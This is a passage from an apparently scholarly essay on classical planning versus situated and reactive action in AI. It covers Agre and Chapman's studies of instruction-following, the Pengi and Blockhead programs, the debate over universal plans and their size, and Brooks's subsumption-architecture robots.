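| Left out of the door | The door is the front door of the building, and one keeps walking in the direction one then faces |
| Down to the end of the street | "Down" does not mean downhill |
| Straight across Essex | Which street is Essex, since no sign near the crossing names it |
| Left up the hill | The hill is the Avenue de Lafayette, the only hill in view from there, and reaching it takes a short detour to the right around a fence |
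| First right | A driveway and a parking lot do not count as the first right, though one may cut across the lot |
| The station is on the left | What a subway station looks like |

The missing sign bothered the walkers, but they still went the right way. The directions also left out how to cross a street and how to get new directions if lost. The instruction to walk to the end of the street depended on people having the sense to disobey it if the street was full of slush or garbage.

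Three walkers on one route are limited evidence, but they show that a plan can work while leaving out most of what its user has to do. Agre and Chapman draw a much broader conclusion. They suggest that every plan depends on innumerable understandings shared by its maker and user, and that this casts doubt on the possibility of a general faculty for constructing plans. The example does not support that conclusion. Someone constructed these directions, apparently without listing the shared understandings, and a planner might also leave things out if its executive could reliably supply them.

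Without the directions, the three strangers probably would not have made that series of turns, so the plan was part of why they walked as they did. But it did not determine each step, as a plan would have to on the plan-as-program view. Agre and Chapman sometimes treat being part of the reason for an action and determining each step as one issue, as when they reject the claim that an agent acts as it does because it has a certain plan. An observer who had read the directions could have predicted the destination and most of the turns, but not the detour around the fence.

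### "Turn left"

The subway walkers filled in what the directions omitted. Agre and Chapman also found people who did something other than what the words specified and still counted as following them. They videotaped pairs of players in cooperative arcade games, where two people move through a maze on the same screen and fight off monsters. One player would often call out "Turn left!", and most often the other did not immediately turn left. Neither player treated this as a mistake or as disobedience, for several reasons:

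- The doorway on the left was still some way ahead, and turning at once would have meant running into a wall.
- A monster behind a door on the right would have shot the player in the back, so the player turned right, killed it, and then turned left.
- In one case, the player went past the turn to pick up a valuable energy pod and then came back.
- There was no left turn but an obviously correct right turn, so the player might assume that the speaker had said "left" by mistake.

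In the game Gauntlet, one player pointed at an imaginary line along the edge of a wall on the screen and said, "Don't go below that line." The monsters always head straight for the players, so anyone who passed the edge would draw them around the corner. Eventually everyone went below the line, although nobody had withdrawn the instruction, because they all understood that it was time to attack those monsters.

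Agre and Chapman explain such cases partly by indexicality and partly by what they call projection and reflexiveness. Projection means that skilled players can foresee what will happen if they follow an instruction and if they do not. A player who can foresee the monsters coming around the wall knows what the line is for, and can therefore tell when it no longer matters. Reflexiveness means that each player relies on the other to see the game in the same way. A player can expect a shout of "No!" to help only if the partner knows which of their actions is wrong.

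Comparing each player's next move with the literal words of the instruction would suggest that the players often disobeyed. Asking what the speaker wanted and what stood in the way would predict their moves better, but the risk is that almost any move could then count as compliance. Agre and Chapman say that viewers of the tapes would generally agree that the players had carried out the instructions, but they give no counts and no test of that agreement. Their account does exclude some moves, such as wandering off to the right for no reason after being told to turn left.

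### Following one's own plan

In both examples, one person gives the instructions and another follows them. Agre and Chapman propose that using one's own plans is much the same. They note that children learn to collaborate before they make plans for themselves, and suppose that the ability to plan grows out of using language in shared activities. Even one's own plan leaves out a great deal, and often works best as a reminder.

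This is plausible for written plans. A person who finds a note reading "call about the thing on Tuesday" may have to interpret it much as a stranger would, though with somewhat better clues. But people who made a plan a minute ago usually remember what it was for and which alternatives they rejected, so they don't have to infer its purpose. They can also change the goal, while the player who hears "Turn left!" cannot do that alone. It is also unclear whether all plans in the head are in anything like a language. Agre and Chapman present the idea as a hypothesis, and their observations of pairs of people cannot test it. A better test would compare how people depart from their own instructions with how they depart from another person's on the same task.

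Their view also needs an account of how interpretation works, and Chapman later built part of one. Chapman (1990), in *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, describes Sonja, a program that plays a video game called Amazon and can take advice from a person. In one scene, the advisor says, "Go in and get the amulet." There is an amulet right beside Sonja's character, but Sonja could get that one without going in, so it searches the picture for an amulet inside the room. A ghost blocks the way, and Sonja kills it. A demon is also in the way, and the advisor says, "Use a knife." Knives in the game can open locked doors or kill monsters, and there are no doors to open, so Sonja throws the knife at the demon while still carrying out the instruction about the amulet.

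Sonja shows that a machine can use instructions without treating them as programs, and it rejects those that make no sense in the situation. But it works in only one game, whose objects and their uses Chapman knew in advance. Its instructions also come from someone else, so it does not test the claim about an agent's own plans. A general theory of interpretation would have to explain how an agent finds the relevant facts when nobody has listed them, how it chooses between two sensible readings, and how it recognizes that an instruction no longer applies, as happened with the one about the line. It would also have to distinguish following a plan loosely from abandoning it.

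Such a theory would also have to address how much computation it takes to interpret a plan. Agre and Chapman allowed interpretation to be arbitrarily complex, so their objection that making plans is intractable could apply equally to using them. They acknowledged that many of the technical questions their view raised were still ill-defined and unanswered. Predicting an agent's actions from its plan would require answers to the same questions, because someone going only by the words "Turn left!" would have predicted that the player would run into a wall.

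## Pengi and the dispute over acting without a plan

Pengi was Agre and Chapman's working example of an agent that acts without a plan. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes the program as engaging in "complex, apparently planful activity" with no explicit model of the world. The program plays only one video game, moderately well. Even so, it drew Agre and Chapman into an argument about whether larger agents could work the same way. It also raises the question of whether Pengi acts without planning or whether its designers did the planning for it.

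### How Pengi plays Pengo

Pengo was an arcade game of the early 1980s. According to Marick's *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman rebuilt a simplified version from memory. The player moves a penguin around a board of ice cubes while bees try to kill it. Bees can sting the penguin at close range or kick ice cubes at it, and the penguin can fight back only by kicking cubes. A kicked cube slides in a straight line and kills any bee or penguin it hits. The bees tend to head for the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a player can't count on a bee staying on course for several moves.

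Pengi has a simulated visual system and a central system that selects the moves. The central system is combinational logic, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. It runs no program and has no memory, so its output depends only on its current input. At each tick of the game's clock, it receives true-or-false values from the visual system and produces three bits, which set the joystick and the button. Chapman told Marick that the AI field at the time rewarded elaborate software, and that he and Agre wanted "the absolute stupidest, most minimal thing" instead.

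The visual system is more complicated. It is based on Shimon Ullman's theory that people learn about a scene by applying short sequences of basic operations, called visual routines, to the image. Pengi's operations include checking whether two things are in line, checking whether anything lies between two points, and finding an object with a given shape, color or way of moving. The system can also place a few markers, which are pointers to places in the image, and keep each one on its object as the object moves. Pengi has almost no memory apart from these markers.

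Suppose the penguin has just kicked a cube and Pengi has to find out what the cube will hit. A marker is already following the cube. One operation starts at that marker, moves across the image in the direction the cube is moving, and places a second marker on the first thing it meets. Other operations can then examine whatever is under the second marker.

Agre calls this visualizing and contrasts it with the simulation that a planner would run in its world model. Pengi does not have to keep a model up to date while everything moves, but it still predicts what a kick will do. The picture and the operations on it therefore do part of what STRIPS needed a world model to do.

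### The-bee-I-am-chasing

Pengi registers things by their relation to the player and their role in what the player is doing, for instance the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking or the-bee-I-am-chasing. Agre and Chapman call this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for expressions like "this" and "here". A conventional program would instead give each bee a name, such as BEE-34, and record its position and heading. If the penguin in Pengi starts chasing a different bee, the-bee-I-am-chasing now refers to the new one, and nothing in the central system has to change.

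Pengi selects its moves using what Agre calls aspects, which read like short sentences about these entities. Suppose the penguin and a bee are in line with an ice cube between them. If the bee is closer to the cube, it can kick the cube first, so Pengi moves the penguin out of the way. If the penguin is closer, Pengi sends it to kick the cube at the bee. The same few gates handle every bee and cube on the board because they don't distinguish one bee or cube from another. This also partly solves the problem of reference that Agre and Chapman had raised about instructions like PUT-ON(A, B). Pengi never has to work out which bee is BEE-34, because its visual system looks for bees by the features that make them matter at that moment.

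Agre acknowledges a drawback of the method. The hyphens in a name like the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty indicate that the aspect is a single token without internal structure, so nothing in it shows that it concerns the same cup as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach. The designers therefore had to choose every entity and aspect and wire up the connections between them. Agre remarks that choosing them was difficult only because the detailed workings of the game were difficult to understand. However, understanding those workings is a large part of what a player needs.

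### The same moves for different reasons

In Pengi's best trick, the penguin uses two ice cubes to attack a bee that no single kick can kill, because no cube is in line with it. If the penguin kicks one cube, the-projectile-cube, to the right, it will slide up against another, the-stop-cube, and come to rest directly above the bee. The penguin can then go around to the top and kick the-projectile-cube down at the bee. Agre and Chapman note that a planning system would construct a four-step plan for this, while Pengi may well make the same four moves without one.

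| Move | Why a simple executive makes it | What leads Pengi to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the left of the-projectile-cube | It is step 1 | No cube is in line with the bee, but a kick from here would put one in line |
| Kick it right | It is step 2 | The penguin is beside the cube, and the-stop-cube is still in place |
| Go to the top of the-projectile-cube | It is step 3 | A nearby cube is in line with the bee |
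| Kick it down | It is step 4 | The penguin is beside a cube in line with the bee, with nothing in between |

They write that an executive would take the last action because "the value of its program counter is four", the program counter being the number that keeps a computer's place in a list of instructions. Pengi kicks because the cube, the bee and the penguin are in the right places, however the cube got there. If a bee kicks the-stop-cube away halfway through, the pieces are no longer in position for the trick, and Pengi does something else. If a different bee moves into line with a different cube, Pengi can kick that one, and may return to the first bee later.

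The contrast is fair to the simplest executives but not to Shakey's PLANEX, which checked the facts before each action and would also have made the last kick because everything was in place. PLANEX's tests came from the plan it was carrying out, so they would cover only that plan's particular cubes and bee, whereas Pengi's tests are wired in and apply to any bee at any time. An observer who watched only an undisturbed run could not tell which kind of system was playing.

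Agre calls a recurring pattern of interaction like this one a routine, and a routine need not be represented anywhere. Chapman gave Marick the example of mismatched bowls in a graduate student household. People take a good bowl from near the top of the stack, wash it and put it back on top, so the good bowls collect there although nobody has decided to sort them. The course notes *Situated Activity* give a similar example from Pengo, with one rule to run away when chased and another to kick through any wall you run into. Together they produce a long flight through one wall after another, although neither rule includes an instruction to repeat anything.

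Agre and Chapman acknowledged Pengi's limits. It played slightly better than Agre and won from time to time, but it lacked the subtler tactics of Chapman, an expert player, because the two of them could not describe those tactics well enough to wire them in. They never finished the network, and it regularly did silly things in situations they had not provided for. Pengi could also see the whole board at all times. They added that most human activities are less hectic, require more remembering and have more complicated goals, and that in a harder version of the game Pengi might sometimes need to refer to a plan.

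### Universal plans and the counting argument

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed another way for robots to act without stopping to plan. A universal plan gives an immediately executable action for every possible situation, so the robot only has to look up the action for its current situation. Schoppers described such a plan as a compact representation of every plan a classical planner could make for the task. In one of his examples, a baby wanders around a table of blocks, knocking them over and moving them. A robot with a universal plan doesn't need a new plan when this happens, because its plan already includes an action for the new arrangement.

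In the winter 1989 issue of *AI Magazine*, Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that such tables would be impossibly large. Ginsberg, a researcher at Stanford, defined a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of primitive actions. An entry that told the robot to stop and think would not count. The argument compares the number of possible universal plans with the number of circuits that could store them:

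1. The robot has *n* sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1. Ginsberg assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings suffice to determine the right action. There are then 2^n situations.
2. The robot has *a* actions and may take any combination of them, which gives 2^a possible responses. A universal plan assigns one response to each situation, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) universal plans.
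3. A circuit consists of *g* gates, each with two inputs and one output. Two inputs have four possible combinations, and the output may be 0 or 1 for each, so there are 16 types of gate.
4. Signals enter the circuit's parts at 2g + a places, two for each gate and one for each action. Each of these signals comes from one of the *g* gates or one of the *n* sensors. There are therefore at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits.
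5. One circuit can store only one universal plan. If there are fewer circuits of a given size than universal plans, most or at least some of the plans will not fit.

Take a robot with a single action, so that *a* is 1 and the circuit only has to determine whether to act. With ten sensors there are 1,024 situations and 2^1,024 universal plans. With 62 gates there are at most 16^62 × 72^125 circuits, or about 2^1,019, so the two numbers meet at just over 62 gates. The requirement then rises steeply:

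| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed for a typical universal plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 62 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 20 million |

Each further sensor nearly doubles the number of gates. At 300 sensors, which is not many for a robot with a camera, the circuit would need more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ginsberg points out that approximating the plan by treating similar actions as the same does not help, because the table is for a robot that has only one action.

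However, the argument concerns typical universal plans, so it doesn't settle whether a particular plan fits in a circuit. With ten sensors and half the gates, 31, a circuit can store at most one in 2^562 of the possible plans, but the plan a robot needs may be among them. For example, the rule "act if sensor 1 reads 1" needs no gates, however many other sensors there are.

Ginsberg knew this, and argued that the plans agents need are unlikely to be such exceptions. One example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 362,880 situations to cover, and a sensor that detects only whether a block has a clear top is little help in choosing the next move. Nilsson had built a universal plan for this task, but only by adding special sensors for how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. In chess, a player about to win the queen need not plan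 what to do if the opponent doesn't save it, but a universal planner must.

Ginsberg also discussed Schoppers's example of the baby. Suppose the baby keeps moving the first block while you fetch the second. Eventually you try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, and your choice depends on where the baby is and whose baby it is. It is hard to see how anyone would have put those responses into a table in advance.

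Ginsberg classified Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that sometimes gives a poor action. He thought this approach was reasonable for a video game or for walking, where speed matters most, but too restrictive wherever an agent could do better by thinking longer. He did not object to planning for every reasonably likely contingency, or even the vaguely likely ones.

### Chapman's reply and Blockhead

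Chapman (1989) replied in the same issue, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, that the counting argument is not specific to action. It shows that an arbitrary function of many inputs needs an enormous circuit, and it would also show that vision is impossible, since an image has many pixels. But vision is not an arbitrary function. Many inputs never occur, and a system can sort the rest into a manageable number of kinds. Ginsberg had noticed that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, but he exempted planners because people evidently figure out what to do in a world that behaves predictably. Chapman replied that Pengi relies on the same predictability.

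Agre later tried to describe this structure in detail with Horswill. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) lists ways in which everyday surroundings keep decisions from interfering with one another. Butter is in the dairy section of every grocery store, so shoppers don't have to remember where each store keeps it. A screwdriver does not stay stuck to the last screw, so nobody has to schedule its use. Cooks mostly avoid conflicts over bowls by owning enough of them. These examples do not fit Ginsberg's assumption that every combination of sensor readings can occur.

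Chapman also replied that Pengi keeps state. A universal plan always gives the same action for the same sensor readings, but Pengi may act differently if its markers are in different places. Chapman cited John Tsotsos's result that a visual system without state or constraints on its input needs exponentially many gates, while one with a small amount of state needs a number proportional to the number of pixels. In later robotics work, *Reactivity and statefulness* identifies plans that are guaranteed to solve problems in which the robot can't observe everything, but that work only if the robot keeps state.

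To show what structure and state can do together, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, which solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. Blockhead copies whatever stack of blocks is furthest to the right. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 possible arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. Its central system has 152 gates. It works as follows:

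1. It puts a marker on any block, walks the marker down until it reaches the table, and moves it back up one block. It then jumps the marker to the right until there is nothing further to jump to. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. It finds another block with the same letter and puts a second marker there.
3. It walks a third marker up from that block into empty space and back down one, which finds the top of the pile. If the second and third markers are on different blocks, something is on top of the block it needs, so it puts the top block on the table and repeats this step.
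4. It moves the block it needs to the place where it is building the copy, which a further marker records.
5. It moves the first marker up one block. If that marker is now over empty space, the copy is finished. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

The 10^56 arrangements make no difference because Blockhead never distinguishes them. It digs out a block the same way regardless of which blocks are on top or in what order. Chapman argued that the problem looks hard only if you start, as planners did, with a database recording what every block is resting on.

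The figure of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which in the actual program read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. The objection that Chapman, like Nilsson, made the problem easy with convenient sensors seems only partly right. Nilsson's sensors were specific to spelling the word, while Chapman's visual operations of finding, walking and jumping are useful for many tasks, and he cited evidence that human vision has similar ones. Only the ability to read letters was unrealistic, and colors could have replaced the letters.

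Blockhead is less like Pengi than Chapman suggests, however, because its choice of the next block depends on a record of what it has already done, while Pengi's last kick depends on where things are now. Blockhead's first marker keeps its place in the stack it is copying, much as a program counter does in a program. As Chapman describes the procedure, nothing in it rechecks the blocks already copied, so if Schoppers's baby took one out of the finished part, Blockhead would apparently carry on with the next letter.

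Chapman thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it works in only one domain, does not improve with practice, and is blind in some new situations. He considered these to be faults of the program rather than of the approach, and hoped that a system able to learn skills from practice would overcome all three. He also distinguished solving a problem, such as a puzzle that can be settled for good, from leading a life, in which similar opportunities recur. Planners suited solving problems, and Pengi's design suited leading a life.

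### Plans stored in advance

Schoppers (1989) defended universal plans on different grounds. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* treats a universal plan as a cache, a store of answers worked out earlier so that the robot can respond faster. Storing more answers takes more space but saves more time. Schoppers thought Ginsberg had argued from one extreme of this trade-off against the other, and defended using more space without storing every answer.

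Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, accepted part of this. He separated pure reactive plans, which specify an action in every situation, from caching reactive plans, which cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. He had always objected to the first kind. If a cache covers only the common cases, the disagreement is about how many cases to store and what the robot should do in the others. Ginsberg thought the robot should plan in those other cases, and he suspected that this planning was most of the difficulty, since looking up a stored plan takes comparatively little computation.

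Five years later, Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, objected that Ginsberg had assumed independent sensors, and instead counted only the situations that can actually occur. If there are *w* of them, the average plan grows in proportion to *w*/log *w*. If every combination of readings is possible, *w* is 2^n and the result is close to Ginsberg's. But Schoppers found that although *N* blocks have roughly *N*^*N* arrangements, actual universal plans for stacking them grow only as *N*³, so doubling the number of blocks makes the plan about eight times as large.

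Variables save space because a single rule, such as "if anything is on the block you need, move it", applies to any block and replaces a huge number of separate entries. Deictic representation saves space for much the same reason. Agre stressed that Pengi has no variables, but putting a marker on whichever bee is now the-bee-I-am-chasing is similar to giving a variable a value.

### Size, speed and completeness

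None of these articles proved what was possible for realistic planning problems. Ginsberg's count covered arbitrary functions, and the replies relied on examples. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström made the question precise for planning problems with STRIPS-like operators in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000). They call a universal plan sound if it gives only actions that are possible in the current state and reports success exactly when the goal holds. A plan is acceptance-complete if it reaches the goal in a finite number of steps from every state from which the goal can be reached. It is rejection-complete if it eventually reports failure from every other state.

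They proved that a sound and complete universal plan can be fast or small. "Fast" means that the time to select each action grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and "small" means that the size of the plan and its working memory are limited in the same way. The fast version stores the first action of a shortest plan for every state, arranged as a tree of yes-or-no questions about the facts. With thirty facts, the robot needs only thirty questions, but the tree may have a billion endpoints. The small version is a planner that replans at every state. It works out a shortest plan, outputs the first action and discards the rest, which takes little memory but possibly a very long time.

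Replanning after every action can fail if the plans are not the shortest possible. In an example from Jonsson and colleagues, the goal is to make the fact *p* true, which takes one action. Another fact, *q*, is irrelevant to the goal. Suppose a planner's every plan starts by switching *q* from true to false or from false to true, and then makes *p* true. Each plan would work if the robot carried it out in full, but a robot that replans after every action will keep switching *q* forever and never make *p* true.

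Jonsson and colleagues' main theorem is that no universal plan for planning problems in general can be both small and fast, even if it only has to be acceptance-complete, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof uses 3SAT, a standard hard problem where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with up to three variables. They construct one set of operators and one goal for all such lists with *n* variables, and encode each list in the initial state. The operators set variables and mark clauses as satisfied, and the goal is to have every clause marked. No solution needs more than 8n³ + 2n actions, so if a small, fast universal plan existed for each *n*, running it for that many steps would solve every 3SAT problem of that size quickly. The polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of increasingly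 hard problems, would then collapse to one of its lowest levels, contrary to the conjecture.

The theorem is stronger than Ginsberg's argument because it concerns problems with a good deal of structure, whose operators have at most two preconditions and never make a fact false. Chapman was right that real tasks are not arbitrary functions, but a short description does not guarantee a small, fast policy. A modest memory would not help, since a small, fast controller with markers could solve the same 3SAT problems if it were complete. But the result does not favor planners either. Jonsson and colleagues note that it rules out any mechanism that is small, fast and complete, including a planner. Pengi is small and fast but incomplete, while a planner that always finds a solution is slow on some problems.

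Jonsson and colleagues also studied programs that choose actions at random. If every action in a problem can be undone, a program that repeatedly picks a possible action at random is small, fast at each step, and will reach the goal with any desired probability if it runs long enough. But by their simplest bound, a problem with only ten facts could take more than five billion steps for 90 percent confidence, so a program can select each action quickly and still take far too long to reach its goal. When they compared a random planner with the established planner Graphplan, neither was consistently faster.

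### Did the designers do the planning?

Schoppers's universal plans clearly involve planning in advance, because a planner constructs them before the robot moves. Pengi's case is more mixed. Agre describes the two-ice-cube trick as "one of the routines we foresaw", and he and Chapman began designing the network by imagining scenarios. A planner would have had to discover that one cube can stop another in line with a bee, but Pengi's designers discovered this beforehand and wired the result into the circuit. Yet Pengi also breaks off, interleaves and combines routines in useful ways that surprised them.

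This makes Pengi weaker evidence about how an agent acquires such routines than about how it uses them. The designers' foresight explains why the circuit contains the gates it does, but during the game nothing in Pengi represents the sequence of four moves. The causal claim therefore fails for Pengi if a plan has to be a representation of what to do. The claim holds if the whole circuit counts as a plan, since the circuit is a policy that determines every move, but then a thermostat also acts on a plan. Vera and Simon instead classified Pengi as a symbol system. However it is classified, Pengi shows that an agent can carry out organized, goal-directed activity without containing a plan of that activity. It does not show that people play this way, or that a plan has no effect on an agent that has one.

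The foresight can also come from practice instead of a designer, with the agent building up a policy gradually, as Chapman hoped. Neural networks have since learned to play board games well without searching through possible moves.

An observer who thought Pengi was following the four-step plan would correctly predict an undisturbed run, although Pengi has no such plan. Someone with the circuit diagram, the screen and the positions of the markers could calculate the next move exactly, but the bees' random movements would soon spoil any longer forecast. Even when nothing else moves, knowing an agent's policy may not make it easy to predict actions far ahead. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, 2012) points out that a reactive plan then fixes exactly one sequence of actions for each starting state. Yet it shows that some compact reactive plans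 have no equally compact description from which one could look up, say, the thousandth action directly, so an observer might have to work through the first 999 to find it.

As for the design claim, Pengi is a good counterexample for fast games with a few recurring situations. Chapman thought no planner could survive in Pengo, which was plausible on the computers of the time. But someone had to study the game, think of the routines and wire them in, and would have to start again for another game. A planner can take on a new task from a description of its operators and goal, though it may be too slow. Chapman accepted that many tasks require making and using plans, but he opposed attaching a classical planner to a reactive system, which he said would "combine the worst features of both approaches". He wanted to study how people use plans before building anything of the kind.

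## Brooks's case against planners in robots

Pengi and Blockhead acted in simulated worlds, where the programmer decides what the program perceives. Brooks distrusted such simulations because they tempt researchers to supply the identity and location of every object, which no computer vision system of the time could do outside very controlled conditions. He built robots that had to get around real offices with cheap, noisy sensors. Jordanous (2020) points out in *Intelligence without Representation* that Brooks had himself published papers on planning and symbolic reasoning in the early 1980s.

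Brooks (1987), *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What To Do Next*, is a short working paper that makes the argument against planners most directly. It answers the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had asked whether sensors were good enough yet for research on monitoring the execution of plans. McDermott called people who thought the subject was ready for study theists, and those who wanted to wait for better sensors agnostics. Brooks declared himself one of McDermott's third group, the atheists, who thought the whole idea of executing a plan was misguided.

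### Two fables about FORTRAN

Brooks argues that dividing behavior into planning and execution rests only on intuition about how people work. He uses two fables about FORTRAN, an early programming language, to show how badly such intuitions can go wrong. In one, a boy who has never seen a computer reads a FORTRAN manual and works out how the machine must be built. Variable names can be up to six letters and digits long and must start with a letter, so the boy concludes that the machine has a separate storage cell for every possible name. He never calculates how many cells that would require, which is about 1.6 billion for the six-character names alone. Then he reaches the chapter on arrays, where one name can stand for a whole list of numbers, and realizes that his theory has a problem.

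In the other fable, neuroscientists receive a working FORTRAN computer. They know that running a program involves compiling, linking and loading it, so they probe the circuits for the areas that do each of these. After many years they have found little but noise. Their best clue is a rotating mechanical device whose sound changes with what the computer is doing, and a popular theory is that it does all the real computing.

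The fables show that someone who only observes a system, or reads a description of what it does, may divide it into the wrong parts. But the computer the neuroscientists study does compile, link and load programs. Their only mistake is to expect each process to have its own place in the circuits. Similarly, a person's plans might be real and guide action even if the brain has no separate planner and executive. The fables are therefore evidence against dividing the machinery in that way more than against the claim that plans cause action, and Brooks said only that the division "may well be" wrong.

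### Removing planners level by level

Brooks describes any planner as an abstraction barrier, a programmers' term for a boundary that lets one part of a system use another without regard to how it works. Suppose a robot has to cross a room. A traditional planner issues the step MOVE from A to B and leaves the rest to the executive. People who built real robots often found that this step needed its own planner to find a path around the furniture. Some robots had another planner below that one to work out how to accelerate the motors. A further planner could handle the currents and voltages, but every designer Brooks knew of had stopped before that level and used an ordinary program that "does the right thing". The designer therefore chooses the level at which planning stops.

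Brooks gives three examples of designers who did without a planner at a level where others used one. In his own robots, one process keeps moving the robot closer to its destination while others running in parallel steer it away from obstacles, so the robot doesn't plan a path beforehand.

Another example is putting a peg into a tight hole. Engineers used to tell a robot arm exactly where to move, which required a precise model of the world and a very rigid arm. Arms a hundred times as heavy as their loads were nearly standard. With force control, the robot tilts the peg and pushes it at an angle that makes it slide rather than stick. The peg slides across the surface until its lowest corner drops into the hole, and then it slides down. No program needs to track the peg's exact position.

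The last example is Marc Raibert's running machines, which had one leg at first and later two or four. Most earlier builders of walking machines had planned where and when to move each foot. Raibert's machines separately maintained their hopping height, forward speed and body orientation, and where their feet landed was a result of this.

Having removed these planners, Brooks proposes eliminating the rest too. Designers would think in terms of processes instead of the states of the world used in STRIPS. Each process would start when the sensors indicate that it may be appropriate, with others in reserve in case the main one fails to start. As designers discover more such processes, they will leave less for the planner to do, until they no longer need one.

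This last step does not follow from the examples. In each of them, the robot can measure how far it is from what it should be doing, using its distance to B, the force on the peg or its running speed, and reducing the error is nearly always right. Something else supplies the target. Brooks writes that for the peg a "planner", which he puts in quotation marks, must arrange things so that the robot cannot help succeeding. At the top of the hierarchy, the problem is which targets to pursue and in what order, and there may be no error to measure. A robot carrying a full tray can get steadily closer to a shut door and still have done things in the wrong order. It also matters little that the boundary between planning and doing is arbitrary, since no exact height separates a hill from a mountain either. The examples do give a reason to try, because designers had assumed that several levels needed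 planners when they did not, and the same might be true one level up.

### How the layers work

Brooks (1986) introduced his design, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*. Conventional robots of the time passed information through a chain of parts for sensing, modeling the world, planning, executing the plan and controlling the motors, and they could not run until every part existed. Brooks instead divided the robot by what it could do. At level 0 it avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it also explores by heading for distant places. Three of the five further levels he listed for the future still involved making or modifying plans. As Gat (1998) points out in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Brooks at first presented the architecture as compatible with the conventional approach.

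Each layer consists of modules, simple machines with a few internal states and a little storage. They send one another messages along fixed wires and have no shared memory or central controller. The designer builds the lowest layer, debugs it thoroughly and never changes it again. A higher layer can then suppress the messages entering a module, replacing them with its own, or inhibit the messages leaving a module, blocking them. Both effects wear off after a set time, so if the higher layer stops sending, the lower one takes over again.

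Brooks's first robot, Allen, was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Suppose it is standing idle, and someone gets in its way soon after it sets off. The modules would interact as follows:

1. Whenlook, a module in the level 2 layer, detects that the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It inhibits wandering, so that the robot stays where it is, and starts a search for open space. The search usually picks out the most distant point in the room.
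2. Pathplan receives this target as an angle and a distance, and sends a heading to Avoid, in the level 1 layer. Pathplan's messages suppress the random headings that Avoid would otherwise get from Wander.
3. In the level 0 layer, Feelforce treats every obstacle on the sonar map as pushing the robot away, more strongly the closer it is, and adds up the pushes. Avoid combines the total with the heading and sends the result to Turn. This suppresses the commands of Runaway, which would simply move the robot away from obstacles. The robot turns and rolls forward.
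4. A person steps in front of it. Collide detects something dead ahead and sends a halt message, and Forward stops the robot. Collide would have sent the same message if the robot had been standing still.
5. The person now contributes most of the push. Avoid combines the new total with the heading from Pathplan, and the robot sets off at an angle.
6. Integrate has been adding up the robot's actual movements, including the detour, so Pathplan can correct the heading. Once the robot is close enough to the target, Pathplan stops sending, and the robot goes back to wandering.

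No module contains the detour, which results from the target, the person's position and the rule for adding pushes. But Pathplan, which Brooks calls a planner, does contain the target. The target is a very small plan because it represents where to go but not how to get there. An observer who could read it would know where Allen was likely to end up but not which way it would go around the person. They could have learned about as much from Shakey's first plan.

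Allen also shows what can go wrong without a route. Errors in the sonar readings sometimes put the target on the far side of a wall. The robot then approached the wall and stopped where the push away from it nearly cancelled the pull of the target. After a few seconds, Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and chose a different target. This is a sensible way to recover when exploring, but a robot delivering a parcel to someone behind the wall would have to find the door.

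### What the robots did

Allen ran for several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had been careful to move slowly. Two people together could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, and Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, describe the robots that followed:

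| Robot | What it did | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Tom and Jerry | Two toy cars that wandered, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects | Four one-bit sensors each, and a program that fitted on a chip with 256 gates |
| Herbert | Wandered around offices collecting soda cans | 24 slow processors, 30 infrared sensors, a laser scanner, and 15 behaviors for the arm |
| Genghis | Walked over rough ground on six legs and followed people | 12 motors, and no central record of where the body or legs were |
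| Squirt | Hid in dark corners and came out toward noises once they had stopped | Weighed about 50 grams and ran on 1,300 bytes of code |
| Toto | Built a map of landmarks indoors and went to places on request | 12 sonar sensors and a compass |

Herbert was the most ambitious of these tests of action without plans, because fetching a can takes several stages. Its designers let it store nothing for longer than three seconds. Brooks reports that it found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than a hundred times, navigated reliably for many hours, and once did the whole job from beginning to end. Its chips also worked loose, on average, at least once every fifteen minutes. Gat, who built robots at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calls Herbert very unreliable and says there is no record of it ever completing the job flawlessly. Both accounts can be true, but one complete run is little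 evidence that the method works for a task with several stages.

Gat suspected that the architecture was partly responsible because it offered few ways to manage complexity. He quotes a critic, Hartley, who found that higher layers interfered so much with the internal workings of lower ones that even a small change at the bottom meant redesigning the whole controller. Gat compares Herbert with Tooth, a small robot finished in 1989 that collected coffee cups and ran dozens of trials without failing. Tooth also had layers and no planner, but its higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding them. Gat acknowledges that Tooth had an easier job than Herbert, so the comparison is only suggestive.

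For jobs such as avoiding people and walking over rough ground, Brooks's robots are good counterexamples to the design claim. They were quick and cheap, and Genghis needed no model of its own legs. They provide much less evidence about jobs that require a robot to do several different things in the right order.

### The world as its own model

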